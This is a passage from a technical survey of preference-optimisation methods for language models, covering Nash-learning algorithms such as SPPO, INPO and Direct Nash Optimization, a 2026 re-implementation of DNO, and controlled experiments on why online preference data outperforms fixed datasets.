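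Extragradient methods also account for the opponent's next move, but they do so by taking a trial step, measuring the win rates there and using them to update the original policy. They also have last-iterate guarantees in general game theory, but each update needs two sets of answers and verdicts. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) cites extragradient and proximal-point versions of Nash learning for language models.

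All these theorems assume exact updates to the probability of every possible answer, but in practice, training uses only the few answers the model samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that online training therefore needs deliberate exploration, and adds it to an iterative Nash method.

### What the guarantees mean after three rounds

INPO's experiments used only three rounds, and the last-iterate bounds are almost uninformative for so few. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at the regularised equilibrium no answer's log-probability is more than $1/\beta$ above the reference model's. The KL divergence between the equilibrium and the untrained reference model is therefore at most $1/\beta$. Nash-MD's bound improves on this only after about $8/\beta$ updates, which is 80 for $\beta=0.1$. INPO's bound is at least four times weaker, so it needs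 at least 320 rounds for $\beta=0.1$ and at least 32 for $\beta=1$. Practical Nash-MD is closer to its theory in this respect because it makes thousands of small updates.

ONPO's faster rate has the same problem. The duality gap never exceeds 1, so with $D=100$ ONPO's bound becomes informative after 40 rounds, compared with 1,600 for plain updates. The theorem also requires a step size of at most 0.5, while Zhang and colleagues tested values from 67 to 200.

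A policy could start to cycle within a few rounds if each round moves it far enough. With $\eta=1$, a full loop in the example takes more than 20 steps, and the first three look like steady progress towards B. With exact updates and SPPO's $\eta=1{,}000$, the policy would write practically only B after one round, only C after two and three, and only A after four. Real training stops far short of the exact update, so its behaviour probably lies between these two cases.

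Falling scores in later rounds aren't enough to show that a model is cycling. SPPO's scores fell after the third of nine rounds, but this could equally be because the model over-optimised against its small judge. Using the training judge to compare the saved models would help to tell the two apart, because it should prefer some earlier models to later ones if the policy is cycling.

### How common are cyclic preferences?

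If three people each rank three answers independently and at random, the majority's preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* cites a proof that cycles arise with high probability under one mathematical model of preferences. Such results depend on how preferences are assumed to arise. Real raters agree far more than random ones when one answer is clearly better, so cycles are most likely among answers of similar quality or on questions where people's values differ.

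Munos and colleagues give an example of why such disagreements might call for an equilibrium. In a population of three groups, the first prefers B to A, the second A to C and the third C to B, and each is indifferent between the other pairs. If the first group has 98 people and the others 101 each, a reward model scores A highest, and a policy that maximises the score always writes A. If the first group has 102 people and the others 99 each, B scores highest instead. The Nash equilibrium gives each answer a probability close to one third in both cases.

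Giving each answer a third of the time treats the groups more evenly, but it doesn't give each person the answer they prefer. A model that could tell the groups apart could do better. If the cycle instead comes from a judge's inconsistency, the judge's mistakes determine the equilibrium probabilities.

The success of preference models is only indirect evidence of cycles. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a preference model was more accurate than a reward model built from the same base model and data. But this may be because two answers are easier to compare when the model processes them together. A reward model's scores also depend on which answers were in its training data, while an ideal preference model's judgment of a pair does not. Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of cycles better by adding a cyclic part to a ranking, and they found only a small gain.

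Comparisons between whole policies support the same conclusion. In Calandriello and colleagues' tests, PaLM 2's judgments ranked the six methods in one consistent order. Munos and colleagues' results contain a cycle: RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat one of the averaged models, and that model beat RLHF. But each win rate was only about 51%, which could easily be noise. These win rates average over many prompts, so they could hide stronger cycles on individual prompts.

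## Direct Nash Optimization and its 2026 re-implementation

Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) starts from the same preference game as SPPO and INPO. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), at Microsoft Research, introduced it in *Direct Nash Optimization* and presented it as a way for language models to improve themselves. The paper describes a theoretical version and a practical one, which is a form of iterative DPO in which a stronger model judges the answers and writes some of them. A re-implementation published in 2026 gives some evidence about how much of the gain comes from the stronger model.

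### The exact update as a classification problem

DNO aims for the same multiplicative-weights update as SPPO. Let $w_t(y)=P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)$ be an answer's win rate against the current policy, and let $\beta=1/\eta$. For any two answers, the exact update satisfies

$$\beta\rho = w_t(y_1)-w_t(y_2),\qquad \rho=\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}$$

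As in DPO, working with pairs makes $Z$ cancel. DNO turns the gap between the two win rates into a target probability $z$ and trains the policy to match it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DNO}}=-z\log\sigma(\beta\rho)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-\beta\rho),\qquad z=\sigma\big(w_t(y_1)-w_t(y_2)\big)$$

With $z=1$ this is the DPO loss, but the real targets are much softer. In the SPPO example, A has a win rate of 61% and C has a win rate of 24%. The target for that pair is only 59%, although A beats C 90% of the time.

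As with SPPO, the convergence proof covers the average of all rounds' policies. Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact update beats the policy before it:

$$P(\pi_{t+1}\succ\pi_t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

The update maximises the win rate against $\pi_t$ minus the KL penalty. An unchanged policy scores one half, so the best policy scores at least that much. In a 2024 talk, also titled *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset described the algorithm as "theoretically guaranteed to monotonically approach the Nash equilibrium", a stronger claim than the proof supports. In the rock-paper-scissors example, every exact update beats the previous policy, but the policy still spirals away from the equilibrium.

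A second theorem bounds the gap between the exact update and what a model learns from a finite number of pairs. The bound is tighter when the answers come from policies close to the target, which is a theoretical reason to sample from the current policy.

### The practical algorithm

The practical version replaces win rates with a judge's scores. It also adds a teacher, a stronger model whose answers compete with those of the student, the model in training. In the original experiments GPT-4 Turbo was both judge and teacher. Each round uses a new set of prompts and goes as follows:

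1. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current policy and add one from the teacher, called the gold answer.
2. Show the judge all six answers together and have it score each from 0 to 6. The rubric adds points for being a recognisable answer, for relevance, for covering much of the question, for covering nearly all of it, for complete correctness, and for being concise and expert.
3. Accept as winners only answers that score 5 or 6, and pair each with every answer that scores at least two points lower. If the winner is the student's, a gap of one point is enough.
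4. Add old pairs, amounting to at most 30% of the previous round's training pairs, 15% of those from the round before, and so on.
5. Train for one pass with the DPO loss, using the model from the start of the round as the reference.

Step 3 lets the student's answer beat the teacher's, which SPIN never allows. Step 4 is meant to stop the policy from returning to behaviour that earlier pairs penalised.

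### Departures from the theory

The DPO loss in step 5 treats every target as 1, as Wu and colleagues pointed out when they compared DNO with SPPO. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target $z$ can never exceed $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. To raise the targets, Rosset and colleagues multiply the win rates and $\beta$ by the same constant, which leaves the exact update unchanged. With a constant of 6, a win-rate gap of 0.5 gives a target of 95%. A large constant weakens their error bound, so they keep only pairs with a wide gap, for which a smaller constant is enough to bring the target close to 1.

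This argument holds only if the gap in win rates is wide, but the algorithm measures the gap in rubric scores, and nobody has checked how well the rubric gap predicts the win-rate gap. The rescaling is also a reason to use a larger $\beta$ than the theory would otherwise call for, but the experiments used 0.05 or 0.1, which are ordinary values for DPO.

The scores also remove the main reason for using a preference game, which is that preferences can form cycles. The judge gives each answer one number, so the answers to a prompt always fall in a single order. Rosset and colleagues call GPT-4 a best effort at a general preference model because it scores the answers side by side. That may make the scores more accurate, but they still can't represent a cycle.

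### The original results

The student was Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback. DNO and the other iterative methods ran for three rounds.

| Method | LC win rate | Plain win rate | MT-Bench | Length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76% | 6.99% | 6.88 | 1,174 |
| SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 11.62% | 7.96% | 6.92 | 1,420 |
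| SPIN | 16.18% | 16.13% | 7.55 | 1,922 |
| Offline DPO | 19.49% | 18.22% | 7.38 | 1,884 |
| DNO, teacher-preferred pairs only | 21.61% | 19.21% | 7.46 | 1,795 |
| DNO | 22.59% | 24.97% | 7.48 | 2,228 |

DNO led on AlpacaEval, but adjusting for length cut its lead over the teacher-preferred version from almost six points to one. SPIN scored slightly higher than DNO on MT-Bench. DNO's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, while its average over the six leaderboard tests rose from 65.2% to 67.5%.

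To test whether the sequence of rounds mattered, Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them and trained the starting model on them in a single pass. The LC win rate on AlpacaEval was 18.58%, four points below ordinary DNO, but the MT-Bench score rose to 7.70. They trusted AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many questions.

A larger run used about 600,000 prompts over six rounds. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.76% to 33.05%, and the plain win rate rose from 6.99% to 34.38%. The abstract reports an improvement from 7% to 33%, which compares the initial plain win rate with the final length-controlled one. The MT-Bench score barely changed, at 6.97, and the answers became more than twice as long.

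### The re-implementation

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, rebuilt the practical algorithm from its published description. They did the runs in the second half of 2024 and reported the results in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* in November 2026. The students were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, and GPT-4o was both teacher and judge. The team relaxed the margin in step 3 only when a student's answer beat the teacher's, and trained LoRA adapters instead of the whole model.

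Their version of AlpacaEval compares each model with GPT-4o and with GPT-4-0613, an older GPT-4, and uses GPT-4o to judge both comparisons, so its scores can't be compared with LC win rates from other studies.

| Model | LC, against GPT-4o | Plain, against GPT-4o | LC, against GPT-4-0613 | Length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, start | 31.71% | 35.51% | 49.64% | 2,237 |
| Offline DPO | 37.02% | 37.58% | 66.40% | 2,173 |
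| DNO, round 1 | 39.01% | 43.04% | 61.44% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.57% | 44.66% | 64.87% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.32% | 48.26% | 70.18% | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, start | 6.77% | 5.47% | 18.40% | 1,375 |
| Offline DPO | 7.05% | 5.85% | 23.27% | 1,465 |
| DNO, round 1 | 9.94% | 10.64% | 33.62% | 2,424 |
| DNO, round 2 | 13.62% | 13.45% | 38.67% | 5,365 |
| DNO, round 3 | 18.44% | 18.53% | 38.20% | 7,506 |

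Both models improved in every round against GPT-4o. Offline DPO was more competitive on Llama against the older opponent, scoring higher than the first two rounds of DNO. Offline DPO trained on answers that 2023 models wrote and GPT-4 rated, so it differed from DNO in its answers and labels as well as in their freshness.

After three rounds the 8B Llama also scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, whose LC win rate against GPT-4o was 41.40%. This is weak evidence for DNO in particular, since Tsai and colleagues note that SimPO, another preference-training method, had already raised an 8B Llama above its 70B counterpart on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard.

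Mistral's answers grew to more than five times their original length, and the scoring step does not control for length. About 5% of Llama's final answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit, so some were cut off.

Tsai and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o as the training judge with a larger open-weight model from the student's own family. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, the smaller Llama reached an LC win rate of 40.13% against GPT-4o, keeping 62% of the gain it had made with GPT-4o as judge. With Mistral Large as judge, the smaller Mistral reached 16.30%, keeping 82% of its gain. It had already reached 16.40% after one round, so the next two rounds brought no further gain. The researchers did not record which model wrote the gold answers in these runs, so the results show only that an open-weight model can do the scoring.

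In the main runs, GPT-4o wrote the gold answers, scored the candidates, served as an opponent and judged the final comparisons. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on its own output. Using GPT-4-0613 as the opponent doesn't solve this, because GPT-4o is still the judge. The study had no human raters and no judge from outside the GPT family.

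The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They tried two learning rates per method, and the choice changed the plain win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. If they chose the rate on the same evaluation they report, the scores are somewhat too high.

Tsai and colleagues' SPPO and online DPO baselines ended at 31.28% and 29.92%, below the Llama model's 31.71% before this training. They had tuned both baselines only with that learning-rate search, and they draw no conclusion about either method. In Wu and colleagues' own runs, SPPO had clearly improved a similar Llama model.

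### Which parts of the algorithm mattered

For the ablations, Tsai and colleagues removed or changed one part of the algorithm at a time, using Llama 3.1 8B in a slightly different configuration from the main run. The table shows results against GPT-4o.

| Version | LC win rate | Plain win rate | Length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 |
| No gold answers | 36.97% | 40.91% | 2,648 |
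| Teacher-preferred pairs only | 37.98% | 38.62% | 4,802 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.17% | 41.99% | 3,207 |
| No reuse of earlier pairs | 35.00% | 41.61% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the LC score by between 6 and 9 points. The version without reuse started from a different checkpoint, and it scored 9.9 points lower than a run that started from that same checkpoint.

Measured by plain win rate, the model did almost as well without gold answers as with them, and its answers were half as long. The large differences appear only after the length adjustment, which Tsai and colleagues had not validated for answers as long as full DNO's. The evidence for reusing old pairs is somewhat stronger, because in the comparison with the same starting checkpoint, the plain win rate also fell without them, by 3.5 points.

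Differences in implementation may matter as much as any of these components. In a separate set of runs with its own training scripts and a limit of 2,000 steps per round, full DNO with the usual two-point margin scored 37.72%. That is 6.2 points below the reference run in the table, about the same drop as from removing the gold answers.

The number of answers sampled per prompt had surprisingly little effect on the LC win rate. It was 44.90% with one answer, 45.96% with three, 43.90% with five and 44.15% with seven, although the number of selected pairs ranged from 6,733 to 68,819. With one answer, every pair compares the student with GPT-4o, so comparisons among the student's own answers were apparently not essential.

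The minimum margin had a similarly small effect. Raising it from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but all the LC win rates stayed between 36.60% and 38.99%. The winners' average score stayed at 5.8 to 6.0, while the losers' average fell from 3.7 to 0.9.

Those results fit *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which found that better winners consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the losers made little difference. If winners matter most, a few good ones may be enough.

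### Self-improvement or learning from GPT-4?

Always choosing GPT-4's answers as winners would train the student to write like GPT-4, just as SPIN trains it to write like its dataset. Pan and colleagues show that online DPO with fixed, high-quality winners essentially reduces to SFT on those winners.

DNO moves away from this case as the student improves. In the re-implementation, GPT-4o's answer won 51% of Llama's new pairs in the first round but 28% in the third. In direct comparisons, GPT-4o beat the student in 25,093 pairs and lost in 2,373 in the first round. By the third, it won 6,057 and lost 7,602. This count favours the student because of the one-point margin for its wins over the teacher, but the same rule applied in both rounds.

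Llama's average rubric score rose from 3.28 in the first round to slightly above GPT-4o's in the third. The gap closed partly because GPT-4o's score fell from 4.86 to 4.26, although its answers never changed. The later prompts may have been harder, or the judge may have scored GPT-4o lower because the answers beside it had improved. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, the final Llama won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one.

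A student that learns from its own winning answers may go beyond imitation, since those answers need not follow GPT-4o's style. But GPT-4o still picked the winners, even in the version without gold answers, which kept 43% of the LC gain. Every DNO experiment used a larger model to help train the student. SPPO comes closer to training without such help, since it uses the small PairRM as its judge and no answers from GPT-4.

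It is less clear whether DNO teaches the student more than copying the teacher would. In Rosset and colleagues' experiments, SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised the LC win rate by less than a point, compared with almost 12 for DNO. However, their learning rate for SFT was a tenth of the one for most other runs, which may have limited its gain. Another reason for doubt is that *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), mentioned under OAIF, found evidence that SFT on a stronger model's answers can match or beat AI feedback.

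The re-implementation doesn't settle this because its SFT baseline was trained on older UltraFeedback answers, many of them probably worse than Llama's own. A more useful baseline would have been SFT on GPT-4o's gold answers with the same training budget as DNO. Rosset acknowledged the teacher's role in the 2024 talk, saying that comparisons with a more powerful model's outputs bring "even bigger improvements" than comparisons among the student's own.

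### What the pipeline cost

The re-implementation needed about two GPT-4o calls per prompt, one to write the gold answer and one to score all six candidates. Tsai and colleagues recorded about 126,000 calls for UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts. In each round, generating the student's answers took three to four hours on four A100 processors, scoring took about two hours with parallel calls, and training took six to eight hours. The whole three-round run took 35 to 45 hours.

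Rosset and colleagues' larger run cost far more. Each of its six rounds cost about \$6,000 to sample answers to 100,000 prompts and \$34,000 to score them with GPT-4, for a total of about \$240,000 excluding training and the gold answers. Training was the cheapest step. Since one sample per prompt did as well as seven in the re-implementation, developers could probably cut much of the sampling and scoring cost by generating fewer answers.

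## Experiments on why fresh data beats fixed data

When GPT-4 judges a small model's answers, as in DNO, its verdicts can give the small model information that the original preference pairs don't contain. But online training usually also beats offline training when the judge is a small model trained on the same pairs as the offline policy. This is harder to explain, because the new answers and verdicts then add no information about what people prefer.

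A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes the argument precise. Let $D$ be the preference pairs, $p^*$ the true preferences behind them, and $S$ all the answers and verdicts from the online run. The true preferences can influence $S$ only through $D$, so

$$I(p^*;S)\le I(p^*;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy can't create any.

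But the inequality only limits how much information is available. A training run may extract just part of it, and most of the proposed explanations are about how online training might extract more.

### The same pairs and the same loss

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison at Google DeepMind. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, trained on human judgments, stood in for people's true preferences and relabelled every pair in the dataset. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs with the IPO loss. The online runs first trained a preference model of the same size as the policy on the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new answers and trained the policy on them with the same loss.

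Both kinds of run started from the same SFT model, which had learned to reproduce the winning and losing answers in the dataset. This left little initial distribution shift between the dataset and the model's own answers.

Tang and colleagues used the golden model to measure quality as the win rate against a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 prompts. They plotted this win rate against the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model, treating the divergence as a budget. In both settings, quality first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Comparing the runs after the same number of steps could therefore have measured one near its peak and the other long past it.

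At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better on all four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Chatbot Arena conversations. Its peak performance was also higher, by a wide margin on summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two. The offline results pooled runs with different learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online results used a single setting, so better tuning can't explain the lead. However, KL divergence doesn't measure compute, and the online runs needed more.

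### Five explanations and their tests

Online training covers more varied answers than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this coverage alone explains its advantage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Replaying the pairs in their original order would have repeated the online run almost exactly. Training on the shuffled pairs improved little on ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the result came close to online training. Light shuffling did not hurt performance. An answer seems to help most when the policy trains on it while still likely to write something similar.

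Tang and colleagues also tested whether poor answers in the dataset were holding offline training back. They had the finished online policy write both answers to every prompt, let the golden model label them, and trained the SFT model on the pairs offline. The SFT model improved only slightly and still performed far worse than the policy that had written its training data.

They regard this as a case that the theory of IPO fails to predict, since the loss should lead to a policy that improves on the dataset's author. The theory promises less than that, though, because the ideal IPO policy also pays the KL penalty. An exact copy of the author $\mu$ would win half its comparisons with the author and score

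$$\tfrac12-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With $\beta=0.1$, this is zero or less once the policy that generated the dataset has a KL divergence of 5 or more from the SFT model. The theory also assumes that this policy could produce any possible answer, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this is the assumption that failed.

Tests with other mixtures of answers suggest that what matters is how close the answers are to those the policy would write itself. Pairs with one answer from the SFT model and one from an early online policy worked about as well as the original data. Pairs with one answer from an early online policy and one from a late one worked worse, even though the two answers clearly differed in quality. Good answers may do little to help a policy that would almost never write them, which could limit how widely Pan and colleagues' finding that better winning answers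 improve DPO applies.

The third hypothesis was that online training works better because its judge classifies pairs more accurately than an offline policy does. A policy can act as a classifier by picking the answer whose log-probability has risen more since SFT. The proxy judge reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on its training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. The online policies stayed slightly below 50% on the fixed dataset, yet they produced better answers. Among the offline policies, accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate.

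This result needs explaining because both kinds of training use a loss that rewards correct classification. An offline policy trains on the same pairs throughout and can learn to classify them. An online policy changes its own data as it learns, so it doesn't train on any fixed set of pairs for long, and it moves probability toward better answers along the way. Offline training achieved its accuracy partly by making the recorded winners less probable and the losers even less probable. The winners' probability also fell in the online runs, but by less.

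To test whether contrastive losses caused the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain SFT on the better of two answers. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, but on the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training was as good or slightly better. With this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run, so the order of the data matters mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of worse answers.

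Larger policies narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Tang and colleagues tried policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters and kept the same small judge. On two of three tasks, the shuffled online data caught up with online training faster than the ordinary offline data did. None of these models is large by current standards, and it is unclear whether larger ones would close the remaining gap.

### What the fixed pairs leave undetermined

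The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair, so it does not directly constrain the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model writes C only once in a thousand times. A small dataset will then probably compare only A and B.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | KL from the reference |
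|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Cautious policy | 0.5994 | 0.3996 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Runaway policy | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Both policies make A one and a half times as probable as B, so their DPO, IPO and SLiC losses are identical. The runaway policy could still be terrible if C is nonsense. In an online run, nine out of ten new samples would be C, so the judge would soon score it, and the KL penalty would reflect how far the policy had moved.

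Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a theorem. They say that the reference model covers a policy with constant $C$ if

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every prompt and answer. Suppose the rewards that DPO implies have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers. DPO's shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, provided that $C$ holds for every possible policy. If some answers have no coverage at all, the shortfall can be infinite.

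RLHF has a similar bound, but its $C$ only has to hold for policies near the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the KL penalty keeps the final policy within a divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference model, so policies further away don't affect the bound.

The difference can be enormous. $C$ is finite because language models give every text some probability. But if the reference model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, a policy that always writes this answer has a ratio of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant for RLHF can also be very large, so the theorem shows where offline training lacks control but doesn't predict how much quality it loses.

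A real network also links the probabilities of different answers, so training on A and B changes C whether or not C is in the data. This can be useful. Take a short, a medium and a long summary, each with a probability of one third, and suppose the model treats length as a single scale with equal steps. In the dataset's only comparison, the medium summary beats the short one. If training raises the medium summary's log-odds over the short one by 2, it also raises the long one's log-odds over the medium one by 2. The long summary ends up at 87%, the medium one at 12% and the short one at 2%.

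The medium summary won every comparison but still lost most of its probability. If the long summary is even better, DPO has extrapolated correctly, but if it is padded, nothing in the dataset will correct the mistake. Song and colleagues use a similarly structured example to explain why DPO often makes both answers in a recorded pair less probable.

### New answers without labels, and old answers with weights

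If the problem is drift towards answers outside the dataset, fresh samples should help even when nobody labels them. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds one term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The DPO part uses the old pairs. For the KL part, the policy generates new answers during training, and the method compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference model, without using a judge.

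On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, from 44.4% to 50.5% as judged by GPT-4, while the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. The 1.4B version's win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, but with only three runs this could be noise. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with only its last four layers trained, started at an LC win rate of 26.0% and reached 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. HyPO still scored below PPO on summaries, so unlabelled samples probably provide only part of the benefit.

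Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, tried to get the same protection without generating any text. They start from what a loss $f(\beta\rho)$ looks like near the beginning of training, when $\rho$ is small:

$$f(\beta\rho)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\rho+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The middle term favours the winner, and the last term penalises drift from the reference model by pulling $\rho$ back towards zero. When the answers come from the current policy, the last term's average gradient is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. If they come from the reference model instead, this stops being true as the policy moves away from that model. In an example with four possible answers and a weak penalty, the two gradients could point in roughly opposite directions.

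Their remedy is importance sampling, a statistical technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

so that pairs the current policy might still write count for more. The weights can vary wildly. If every token in two 100-token answers becomes 2% more probable, $w$ is about 52, and if every token becomes 2% less probable, $w$ is about 0.018. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight, and a cap of about 2.7 worked best on summaries.

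They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B. In summarization with a weak penalty, ordinary DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version did not decline. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers to the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rates were 6.3% for the weighted version and 5.8% for DPO, too close to show which was better.

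During training, the ratios between the two models' probabilities fell, so more and more pairs stopped having any effect. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping. Reweighting can't add answers missing from the dataset. Their main results include no online run, so it is unclear how much of the gap with online training the method closes.

### Fresh data helps most when good answers are rare

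How far the policy has to move also affects whether a fixed dataset is enough. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied this distance in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using tasks in which length alone decided which answer was better.

In the first task, the shorter answer always won, so the best answer was far from what the reference model normally wrote. In the second, the answer closest to the dataset's average length won, a length the reference model already produced often. The third task again favoured short answers, but 95% of the dataset's answers were artificially short, so the dataset no longer resembled the reference model's output.

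A reward model learned each rule from preference pairs, and PPO trained the policy on samples that varied in how recent they were. Fresher samples clearly helped when short answers won, and they helped most when the dataset was also skewed. They made almost no difference when the target was the average length. A toy problem with ten-token answers showed the same pattern, and fresher samples also raised the reward of Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic set of instructions.

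The benefit of training against losing answers followed the same pattern. DPO beat SFT on the winners when the best answers were unlikely, and the two were about equal when the best answers were common. Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects by arguing that SFT on good answers spreads probability over all of them, while on-policy sampling and contrastive losses concentrate it on a few good answers, and do so faster. The benefits also add up, since DPO with fresh answers did better than offline DPO and PPO on both short-answer tasks.

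Human raters tend to prefer longer answers than a reference model usually writes, so real preference training often resembles the hard case. That may be one reason online methods regularly win on chat benchmarks. It also suggests that a model whose typical answers are already close to the best should gain less from fresh data. Chatbot Arena may be such a case in Tang and colleagues' experiments, although they did not measure how likely good answers were at the start.

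Tajwar and colleagues also found a case where the winners' probability did not fall. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, the winners became more probable and the losers less probable. In many of these pairs, different models had written the two answers. The clearer difference between the answers and the larger policy may have made it easier to raise the winner's probability while lowering the loser's.

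### A separate judge may learn more from the same pairs

These explanations concern which answers the policy is trained on. Online training usually also adds a separate preference model, and that model might be what makes better use of the data.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations and found most support for one based on the generation-verification gap (introduced under self-rewarding models). If judging answers is easier than writing them, a reward model can learn people's preferences from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward model, a much smaller set than all policies.

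Suppose raters prefer summaries that mention a date. A reward model can capture this with a single feature. DPO has to express the same rule through the probabilities of thousands of words, and it can also lower its loss by memorising which summaries won.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, make a similar argument and test it. They call a separate model with a score as its output an explicit preference model, and a policy whose probabilities imply the scores an implicit one. For a learner that picks the best of $|\mathcal F|$ candidate models from $n$ pairs, they prove that with probability $1-\delta$ the error is at most

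$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}$$

With 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.020 for a thousand candidates and 0.047 for a billion. Neural networks aren't finite lists of candidates, so the formula only shows why a simpler class of models might learn faster.

The researchers then trained both kinds of model on randomly assigned labels. The implicit model, based on Pythia 1.4B, memorised them almost perfectly, while the explicit one did no better than guessing. The two models differed only in the output layer. The explicit model could presumably have memorised the labels with enough training, so the test is better evidence of how easily each model memorises than of what it can represent.

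Their offline method, DP3O, trains an explicit preference model on the old pairs and uses its predictions to soften the labels. The loss has the same form as DNO's. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that the recorded winner really is better, the target is

$$z=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is DPO. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\hat p=0.6$, the target is 80%, so an uncertain judgement no longer pushes the policy towards 100%.

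The main comparison used Pythia 2.8B and about 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's dialogues. A golden reward model built on Mistral-7B supplied the labels and measured the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds with eight new answers per prompt. The scores below average two win rates, one against the SFT model and one against the dataset's winning answers. The noise columns give the scores after Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the labels.

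| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.26% | 49.13% | 37.62% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 67.95% | 59.60% | 39.89% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.69% | 54.40% | 11.33% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closed only half of the gap to iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable. DP3O scored 82.7% against the SFT model, close to iterative DPO's 84.3%. It scored 53.2% against the dataset's winning responses, which were harder to beat, while iterative DPO scored 61.1%.

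Softening every label by the same amount made DPO worse, so the gain depends on knowing which labels are doubtful. The gain was smaller on larger models, where DP3O raised the LC win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% with Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% with Llama-3-8B.

With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO did far worse than offline DPO. Its policy won only 17% of comparisons with the SFT model it started from, while the offline policy won 52%. Random errors in a fixed dataset partly cancel out, but a preference model trained on them can turn them into consistent mistakes. Picking the best and worst of eight answers then favours those on which the mistakes are largest. The score also fell each round, from 19% to 13% to 11%. DP3O was the most robust of the three, probably because its noisy preference model gave less confident predictions.

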